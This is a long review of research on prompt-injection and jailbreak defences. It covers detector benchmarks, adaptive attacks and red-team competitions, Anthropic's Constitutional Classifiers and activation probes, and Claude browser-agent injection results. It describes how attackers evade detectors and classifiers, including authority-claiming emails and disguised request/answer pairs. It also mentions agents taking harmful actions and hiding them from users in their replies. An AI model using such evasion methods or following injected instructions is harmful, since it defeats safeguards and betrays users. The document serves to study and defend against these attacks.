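Some newer classifiers raise fewer false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), general safety classifiers flagged between 0% and about 11% of the NotInject prompts, depending on the classifier and the number of suspicious words. But NotInject contains no attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks these classifiers miss.

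### Attacks that read like office work

Many of the injections that got past the four detectors read like notes about company policy or routine administrative steps. They contained no threats and didn't tell the model to ignore its instructions. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors can't flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms.

Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails a day, and 500 of them ask someone to follow an ordinary office procedure. One of the 500 is an injection. If its wording is no different from the rest, a detector with a threshold low enough to flag it will also flag the other 499.

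OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, and that filters placed in front of an agent don't usually catch them. It compares detecting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should probably pay if the approval is real, but the same sentence is an attack if it isn't. A detector that checks only the email cannot distinguish the two cases.

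They tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed some authority for the assistant to act. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.43 at telling the two versions apart, and PromptGuard 2 had 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier could presumably learn to spot claims of authority, but it would then also flag the true ones.

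From this they argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always invent a circumstance that would make the request proper if it were real. The argument is strongest where nobody can check the claim. A refund system with its own record of approvals could check this one, but doing so goes beyond classifying text.

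### What static tests reward

A static test can show that a defence recognises older attacks, but its developers may have trained it on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate was 2% with AgentDojo's static attack and 96% with their adaptive attack.

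The problem is even clearer with GPT-5 Mini, on which the static attack never worked, with or without a detector. Using no detector would therefore get a perfect score on that test. As models learn to resist well-known attacks, old test sets become less useful for telling good detectors from ineffective ones.

Static tests can also rank models wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested injections from real web pages on seven agents that had no detector, first unchanged and then with up to 64 attempts to adapt them. The unchanged injections worked on 0.59% of tasks with Kimi K2 and 2.05% with Claude Sonnet 5, which made Kimi look safer. After adaptation, they worked on 95.41% of tasks with Kimi and 30.66% with Sonnet.

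Years ago, simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke newly published defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues want developers of language-model defences to try as hard as they can to break their own defences before publishing them.

### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered several models and defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but weren't told whether a defence was in place.

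People and the automated attack both attempted 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the automated attack succeeded in 69%. This compares up to several hundred people with a single automated run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 alone, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

Individual attempts usually failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts worked without a detector and 23.8% worked with PromptGuard 2. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. Participants chose which challenges to work on and may have reused texts that had worked elsewhere, so the two groups of attempts aren't properly comparable. Against GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of attempts worked, with or without the detector. The choice of model again seems to have mattered more than the detector.

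### How much this matters in practice

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. Many of the injections that researchers have found on the web are unsophisticated.

Chen and colleagues provide another reason to keep a separate detection step. They asked 15 models to classify web pages as safe or injected, and also had the same models carry out tasks on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had identified the page as an attack in the classification test. A separate check could therefore stop many attacks that an agent would follow during a task, at least when the attacker isn't adapting to the check.

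The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had plenty of computing power and saw the detector's score as well as its decision, advantages that a real attacker might lack. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, rather than how much effort it would take to break it.

Hiding the score would help less with the three open detectors, since an attacker can download a copy and read the scores. Keeping the design secret may not help much either. The automated attack succeeded against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with it.

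A deployed service can also limit attempts and ban accounts. In scenarios where the automated attack beat one of the four detectors, it made a median of 21 to 93 tries before its first success, depending on the detector and model, compared with 13 to 58 without a detector. A service that suspended accounts after a few flagged messages could stop many attackers before they succeeded.

The value of such a limit depends on how often each attempt works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 5% chance of beating the most resistant model and a 59% chance of beating the least resistant. Real attackers learn from their failures,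 so their chances should be higher.

Limits are more useful against jailbreaks than against indirect injection, because someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has to send it messages, which its operator can count. An attacker who plants text in a web page can first practise on their own copy of the agent and publish only the version that works. The victim's account then reads that text, and banning the victim would not stop the attacker.

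### Detectors tested since

Some developers have since tested their detectors against adaptive attackers. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tried to supply some of the context that earlier detectors lack. Their detector, CAD, judges each sentence of a document in relation to the user's request and the rest of the text. It combines two embeddings:

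sentence features = embedding of the sentence alone, together with (embedding of the request and whole document − embedding of the same text without the sentence)

The second part measures how much the sentence changes the overall meaning. A small classifier uses both parts to decide whether to remove the sentence before the agent reads the document.

The researchers compared CAD with three of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had tested. They used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and ran it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer test with longer and more complicated tasks. Their adaptive attacker could observe the protected agent but didn't know how the detector worked.

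| Detector | AgentDojo, static attack | AgentDojo, adaptive attack | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, adaptive attack | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 62.6% | 35.6% | 36.7% |
| Protect AI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 47.4% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |

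CAD allowed fewer adaptive attacks than the other three detectors and interfered less with ordinary work than Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. The agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with Protect AI's detector in place.

But this attacker was fairly weak. Without a detector, its adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static template. It beat PIGuard in 26.7% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues' attack beat it in 49% to 71%, depending on the model. Their attack could well beat CAD in much more than 8% of cases.

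Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik also trained versions of CAD on reworded injections. On AgentDojo, this could reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks to zero, while the agent completed modestly fewer tasks. On simulated GitHub work, it prevented few additional attacks and made the agent much less useful. An operator would therefore need to tune the detector to the application.

*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages and needs no training. Its developers tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on a question-answering test and 23.20% on a version with longer documents. The developers tried only one injection design, made for this filter, which is a narrower test than letting an attacker keep revising the injection.

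The best result came from a filter with the much simpler job of stopping secrets from leaving, whatever the attack looked like. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and learned from its failed attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, which ran in the application's own code and checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is much harder to build for an agent that sends emails or pays refunds, because the same action can be right for one request and harmful for another.

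## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for a few kinds of harmful content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, however the user asks for it. They resemble a filter for secrets, which only has to recognise the secrets, not the attacks. They are probably the best evidence that specialised detection can work, at least against jailbreaks.

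Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They reason that someone without scientific training needs detailed, correct answers at every stage of making a weapon, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on only some questions is much less useful to that person. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation is only an illustration, since real attackers can retry a step or look up the answer elsewhere.

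### From written rules to a detector

The method starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turn the list into a detector in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse harmful requests writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
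2. Language models and other software vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

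Both classifiers are language models. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as the model writes it. The input classifier also learns to block requests that set up a private code for the reply.

A constitution describes the harm to be prevented, which changes much more slowly than the attacks recorded in a list of DAN prompts. To change the rules, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without modifying Claude. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that training the main model on successful attacks was less reliable, because what a model learned this way often didn't carry over to other settings, for example from text to code.

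The method still depends partly on known attacks, because its second and third steps use them. Its advantage over a list of such attacks has to come from catching jailbreaks that are missing from the training data.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the programme (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

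None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine reports had more than six answers that met that standard. No report had more than five answers that matched the unprotected model's detail. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the text.

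The researchers then reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded on a model with no training to refuse, 14% on a model with safety training, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The success rate was low even on the first model, probably because participants had often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer very harmful. Even so, the classifiers reduced it far more than safety training did.

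However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A detector that refuses so many ordinary requests can be useless even if it is very hard to get past.

### A less strict version

For a practical version, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and added many more examples of permitted content to the constitution. They tested this version with automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used techniques missing from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 95% of those 5,681 jailbreaks with the classifiers and 14% without them. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the jailbreak success rates as 4.4% with the classifiers and 86% without them.

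The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These figures are for a constitution that covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider constitution from the bug bounty, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Covering more kinds of harm probably explains at least part of the difference.

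Anthropic then let the public attack a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025 by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counts 339 serious participants, meaning those who got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

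The conditions helped the attackers in some ways. An automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to see whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers. But the attackers were limited to a week, and real attackers have longer.

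### Judging the whole exchange

The first system read the input and the output separately, so attackers learned to disguise a request and its answer so that neither looked harmful without the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such disguises also made the model worse at answering. One disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. But Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less accuracy to disguises, so reading the input and output separately could become more dangerous with each upgrade.

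Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the user's messages. They used their existing input classifier for this, without any special training. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the output.

Anthropic then reduced the classifiers' compute use by checking exchanges in two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so many false alarms are acceptable there, and the small classifier passes on about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a probe on Claude's internal activity replaces the small classifier and passes on about 5.5%.

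The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute is shown relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Model protected in the attacks | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
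| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Adding this system would raise the cost of running Claude Opus 4 by roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

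There is only weak evidence that the final system is also the hardest to beat. It had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while the version with two classifiers would average 1.7 in that many attempts at its observed rate, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the separate classifiers. This is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, though the protected models and some of the questions and rewards also changed.

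Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, one against the exchange classifier and none against the last two systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but similar experts might well beat it too.

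Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall must have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic, because the separate classifiers in the table already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system even refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is still very low, and the false positive rate can hardly be higher, because the refusals include correct ones. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a rate of 0.05% would produce at most about 500 false alarms, compared with 9,990 at a false positive rate of 1%.

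### A check on internal activity

As Claude processes each token, every layer of the model produces a set of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

probe score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + constant

In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't flag a whole reply. They also give more weight to the points where the probe's score for harm is highest, because many harmful replies begin harmlessly and a probe trained equally on every token would learn to flag ordinary openings.

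The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token.

They compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during red-teaming, after setting each one to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of conversations. The probe did almost as well as the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and about 1.4% of the attacks got past it. The two detectors often made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system uses

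final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This test was static, so it doesn't measure how the probe would perform against someone trying to fool it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. The attacks on the final system partly support this, because attackers had to get past the probe or the combined score.

### Fitting the probe to a new model

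Cunningham and colleagues' probe read the activations of the model it protected, which was Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments and Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. Like any other probe, it needs refitting when that model is upgraded.

An old probe might still produce scores on a new model of the same size, with no error message to show that the scores had become meaningless. This could be serious in a two-stage system, where the second classifier receives only what the probe passes on. A bad probe could fail to pass on attacks that the second classifier would have caught. The developer would need to test the probe separately before switching models.

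Refitting the probe should be fairly easy, though. The training examples are text, so engineers can run them through the new model, record its activations and learn new weights. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on only about a quarter of their examples and found that more didn't help. The engineers would also have to reset the thresholds and repeat the red-teaming. The original red-teaming probably took far more human effort than refitting the weights would.

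The second-stage classifier reads only text, so it can stay in place when Claude changes. If the new Claude can read disguised text that the classifier can't, the refitted probe may still catch it. Using both gives some protection during an upgrade, provided someone refits the probe in time.

### A narrow target

Constitutional Classifiers have done much better than the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, but their task is easier. Detailed instructions for purifying a nerve agent are recognisable from their subject, whereas an injected instruction to pay a refund may look exactly like a genuine one, so no similar list of forbidden content would catch it. Attackers also can't download Anthropic's classifiers and practise on them in private, as they can with the open detectors. The classifiers' success is therefore weak evidence that a detector could stop prompt injection, including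 in Claude's own browser agent, which has separate protections.

The protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 were "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks (Anthropic, 2025). They don't cover most of the subjects in earlier jailbreak tests, such as fraud or psychological manipulation. This helps explain why Franco found so many successful jailbreaks on Claude models that had such safeguards.

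Even on the subject they cover, the classifiers can't always separate harmful requests from useful ones, because vaccine researchers and weapon makers may need the same knowledge. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry-related questions than for ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

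An average over all traffic does not show this. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in 20 of those requests was refused. Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers after checking their organisation and security practices, but the checks add delay and may exclude researchers outside established institutions.

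### Current Claude models

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer and is only for vetted organisations. The safeguards cover cybersecurity as well as biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers it instead.

Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The update took weeks and didn't require a new version of Fable, which is the flexibility Sharma and colleagues had hoped for. But the classifier still blocked virology,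 toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable for their research.

People have bypassed these newer safeguards too. In June, a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity protections reached the US government, which responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users from 12 June to 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that the researchers' technique had revealed. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which makes the model less useful to ordinary programmers.

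*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable 5.2, the newest version, still has cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It is less clear whether Fable uses the design with a probe, because Anthropic's August account of the biology safeguards describes separate, smaller AI systems trained from a constitution but doesn't mention a probe.

The safeguards may have little effect on other scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research by agents, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. It gives only Mythos's score for protein design, which is much closer to the blocked subjects.

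## Claude as a browser agent: new models and new detectors compared

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Anything Claude opens could contain an indirect injection. The Constitutional Classifiers don't screen for injected instructions, so the extension has its own detectors.

Anthropic has tested several Claude models with and without these detectors, so readers can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new detector.

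### Four models and two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it compared four models under three conditions: without safeguards, with the extension's original safeguards, and with an improved set. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
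| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 with the original safeguards succeeded 10.8% of the time. Switching to Opus 4.5 would have lowered the rate to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adding the improved safeguards would have lowered it to 1.9%. Upgrading from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made almost no difference. Each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the gap between 1.9% and 1.4% could be due to chance, but the effect of the improved safeguards is far too large to be.

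The safeguards include classifiers that scan all untrusted content before Claude uses it, looking for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flags something, the system steers Claude's behaviour. The improved set has a better classifier and a better way of steering Claude. It also has a better system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), according to the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's published report on that model's capabilities and risks. The chart therefore shows the combined effect of these changes, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from detection. It also gives no false positive rate.

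The attacker was an automated program that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. It had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the success rate covers only the injections that Claude encountered. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the results. Anthropic found that it sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but hardly ever missed a real one, so the true rates may be a little lower. A more serious concern is that an attacker with new techniques might do better, because Anthropic's staff knew the tested ones when they improved the classifiers.

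### Coding and screen use

For agents that operate a whole computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, however, the Opus 4.5 card reports a larger improvement from the new model than from added safeguards. Anthropic tested these agents with Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks automatically. The models used thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Single attempts succeeded 14.2% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards and 9.1% with them. None succeeded against Opus 4.5, even without safeguards.

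Given 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 85.7% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards and 92.9% with them. The safeguards made single attempts less likely to work but did not stop a persistent attacker.

Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection varied widely by task. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card that 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed, while a single attempt in screen use succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the screen-use success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on this test, so Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks for it. Opus 4.6's much worse result could come from the attacks, the model or both.

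### Opus 4.8 and the 31.5% figure

By May 2026, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was close to zero on the automated browser test, so Anthropic had professional red-teamers look for new attacks in more complex web environments. It kept 129 of these as scenarios, with ten attempts in each. A program checked whether each attempt had worked. The table shows the results with thinking turned on.

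| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 6.2% |

A VentureBeat headline used the 31.5% figure for how often attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. Attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios (62.8%) without safeguards, and in five with them.

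In the November chart, the improved safeguards cut attack success by 80% to 86% on every model. This time they reduced successful attempts by anywhere from 53% on Sonnet 4.6 to 98% on Opus 4.8, possibly because Anthropic's safeguards now included probes, which could easily work better on one model than another. Mythos Preview was by far the most resistant model without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 did better once both had them. An operator who chose between the two based only on the model's own resistance would have picked the less secure combination of model and safeguards.

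The upgrade from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 also made some attacks easier. Without safeguards, the share of Shade's attempts that worked rose from 2.34% to 7.03% in coding and from 0.46% to 7.14% in screen use. Safeguards lowered the Opus 4.8 figures to 2.09% and 5.11%, so in screen use the new model with safeguards was still much easier to attack than the old one without them. Like a detector, a model that resists injections by being suspicious has false positives. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 a better balance overall because it mistakes harmless content for an injection less often and disrupts fewer legitimate tasks.

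The effect of thinking also depended on the setting. With thinking off, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in coding (17.44% of attempts) but less often in the browser (17.8%).

### Opus 5 with auto mode

In July, Anthropic ran the same 129 browser scenarios on Claude Opus 5 for the model's *System Card* (2026). Without safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded, across 11 scenarios. None succeeded with a set of safeguards called auto mode.

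In auto mode, probes check incoming material, such as the text of a web page, before Claude acts on it. A classifier then checks the actions Claude tries to take and blocks those that look dangerous, so it can stop an attack even if the injected text looked harmless.

The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the tests where Anthropic tried an old and a new model, each with and without safeguards. All rows except the first are for models with thinking.

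| Test and upgrade | Old model, no safeguards | New model, no safeguards | Old model, with safeguards | New model, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Screen use, Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 2.09% | 0.18% |
| Screen use, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 5.11% | 0.25% |
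| Browser, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.08% | 0% |

Adding safeguards to the old model helped more than replacing it in the two browser tests, but less in the coding and screen-use tests. Differences in the safeguards may explain this more than anything specific to browsers. The last row is for auto mode, which checks actions as well as incoming text, whereas the 2026 coding and screen-use tests used only probes.

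The Opus 4.8 results also let us compare two sets of safeguards against the same attacks. With thinking enabled, attackers succeeded in five scenarios against the May safeguards and in one against auto mode. With thinking disabled, they succeeded in none against the May safeguards and in one against auto mode. These counts are too small to show that auto mode is better, though it may well be.

Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. The card gives no browser figure for this common arrangement of probes alone, so a user without auto mode can't tell how close to zero the risk is. The card also doesn't report how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked in these scenarios. That matters because safeguards can interfere with ordinary work, as some of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested did.

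### Why ten attempts are not ten times as dangerous

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark uses attacks from a public arena where people compete to break models. Gray Swan selected the attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

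If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rate is fairly close to this for ten attempts, at 33.6%, but far lower for a hundred, at 63%.

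The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attackers have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 4.7%, but the formula now gives 34% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe.

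Successful attacks in the browser test were also concentrated in a few scenarios. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in 31% of scenarios, but only 8.5% had one. About 48 attempts succeeded, all in the same 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts worked.

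An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular application. An attacker may need only two or three tries if the application resembles one of the easy scenarios, so a limit on attempts will do little. In an application that resembles one of the hard scenarios, a hundred tries from the same collection of attacks may all fail, though an attacker who invents new attacks could still succeed.

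### Replacing a worn-out benchmark

By May 2026, ART had become too easy for Claude. When the models used thinking, attackers with a hundred attempts succeeded 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7, 9.6% against Opus 4.8 and 15.9% against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said that measurements at such low rates were noisy, that people had designed the scenarios and attacks with earlier models in mind, and that ART tested only agents that call software tools, not those that write code or use a browser.

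These figures cover only indirect injections. In November 2025, Anthropic also published ART results that included jailbreaks and direct injections, which raised success rates for every model. The 63% for Opus 4.5 may come from that broader version, so it is unsafe to conclude that the rate fell from 63% to 9.6% in six months.

The Opus 5 card describes a new benchmark that Anthropic adopted with Claude Sonnet 5. Gray Swan built it with several developers and government institutes, using 1,130 attacks from a later competition with 28 new scenarios. It selected attacks that worked well across models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so extra safeguards can't explain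 Claude's lead.

Harder attacks explain why Claude appears to have become easier to attack between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. The published browser figures without safeguards are 8.0% for Opus 4.5, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% on the new browser test but close to zero on the earlier automated one.

The coding figures have the same problem. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8, but Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker in between because the old one could no longer beat the latest models. Anthropic warns against comparing those results with the ones in earlier system cards. The tests also differ in who judges success, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. The drop in success rate from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more reliable because both models faced the same attacks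 in the same scenarios.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Even a shared set of attacks can favour one model. The best evidence comes from the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Its organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. In most scenarios, an attack had counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply, so the user would not notice.

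Attacks that had beaten resistant models often worked on other models too, but attacks that had beaten vulnerable models rarely worked on resistant ones. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

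The organisers suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, though 44 attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks seem more transferable than they are. Many attacks failed when they were repeated on the model they had originally worked on.

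Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A similarity search would probably catch most of that group once someone had stored an example, even after the operator changed models. False reasoning, the disguise that Ye and colleagues studied, was the most successful technique in the competition, but a few others worked better when the organisers tried attacks made for one model on another. The organisers think this may be because the format for reasoning differs between models.

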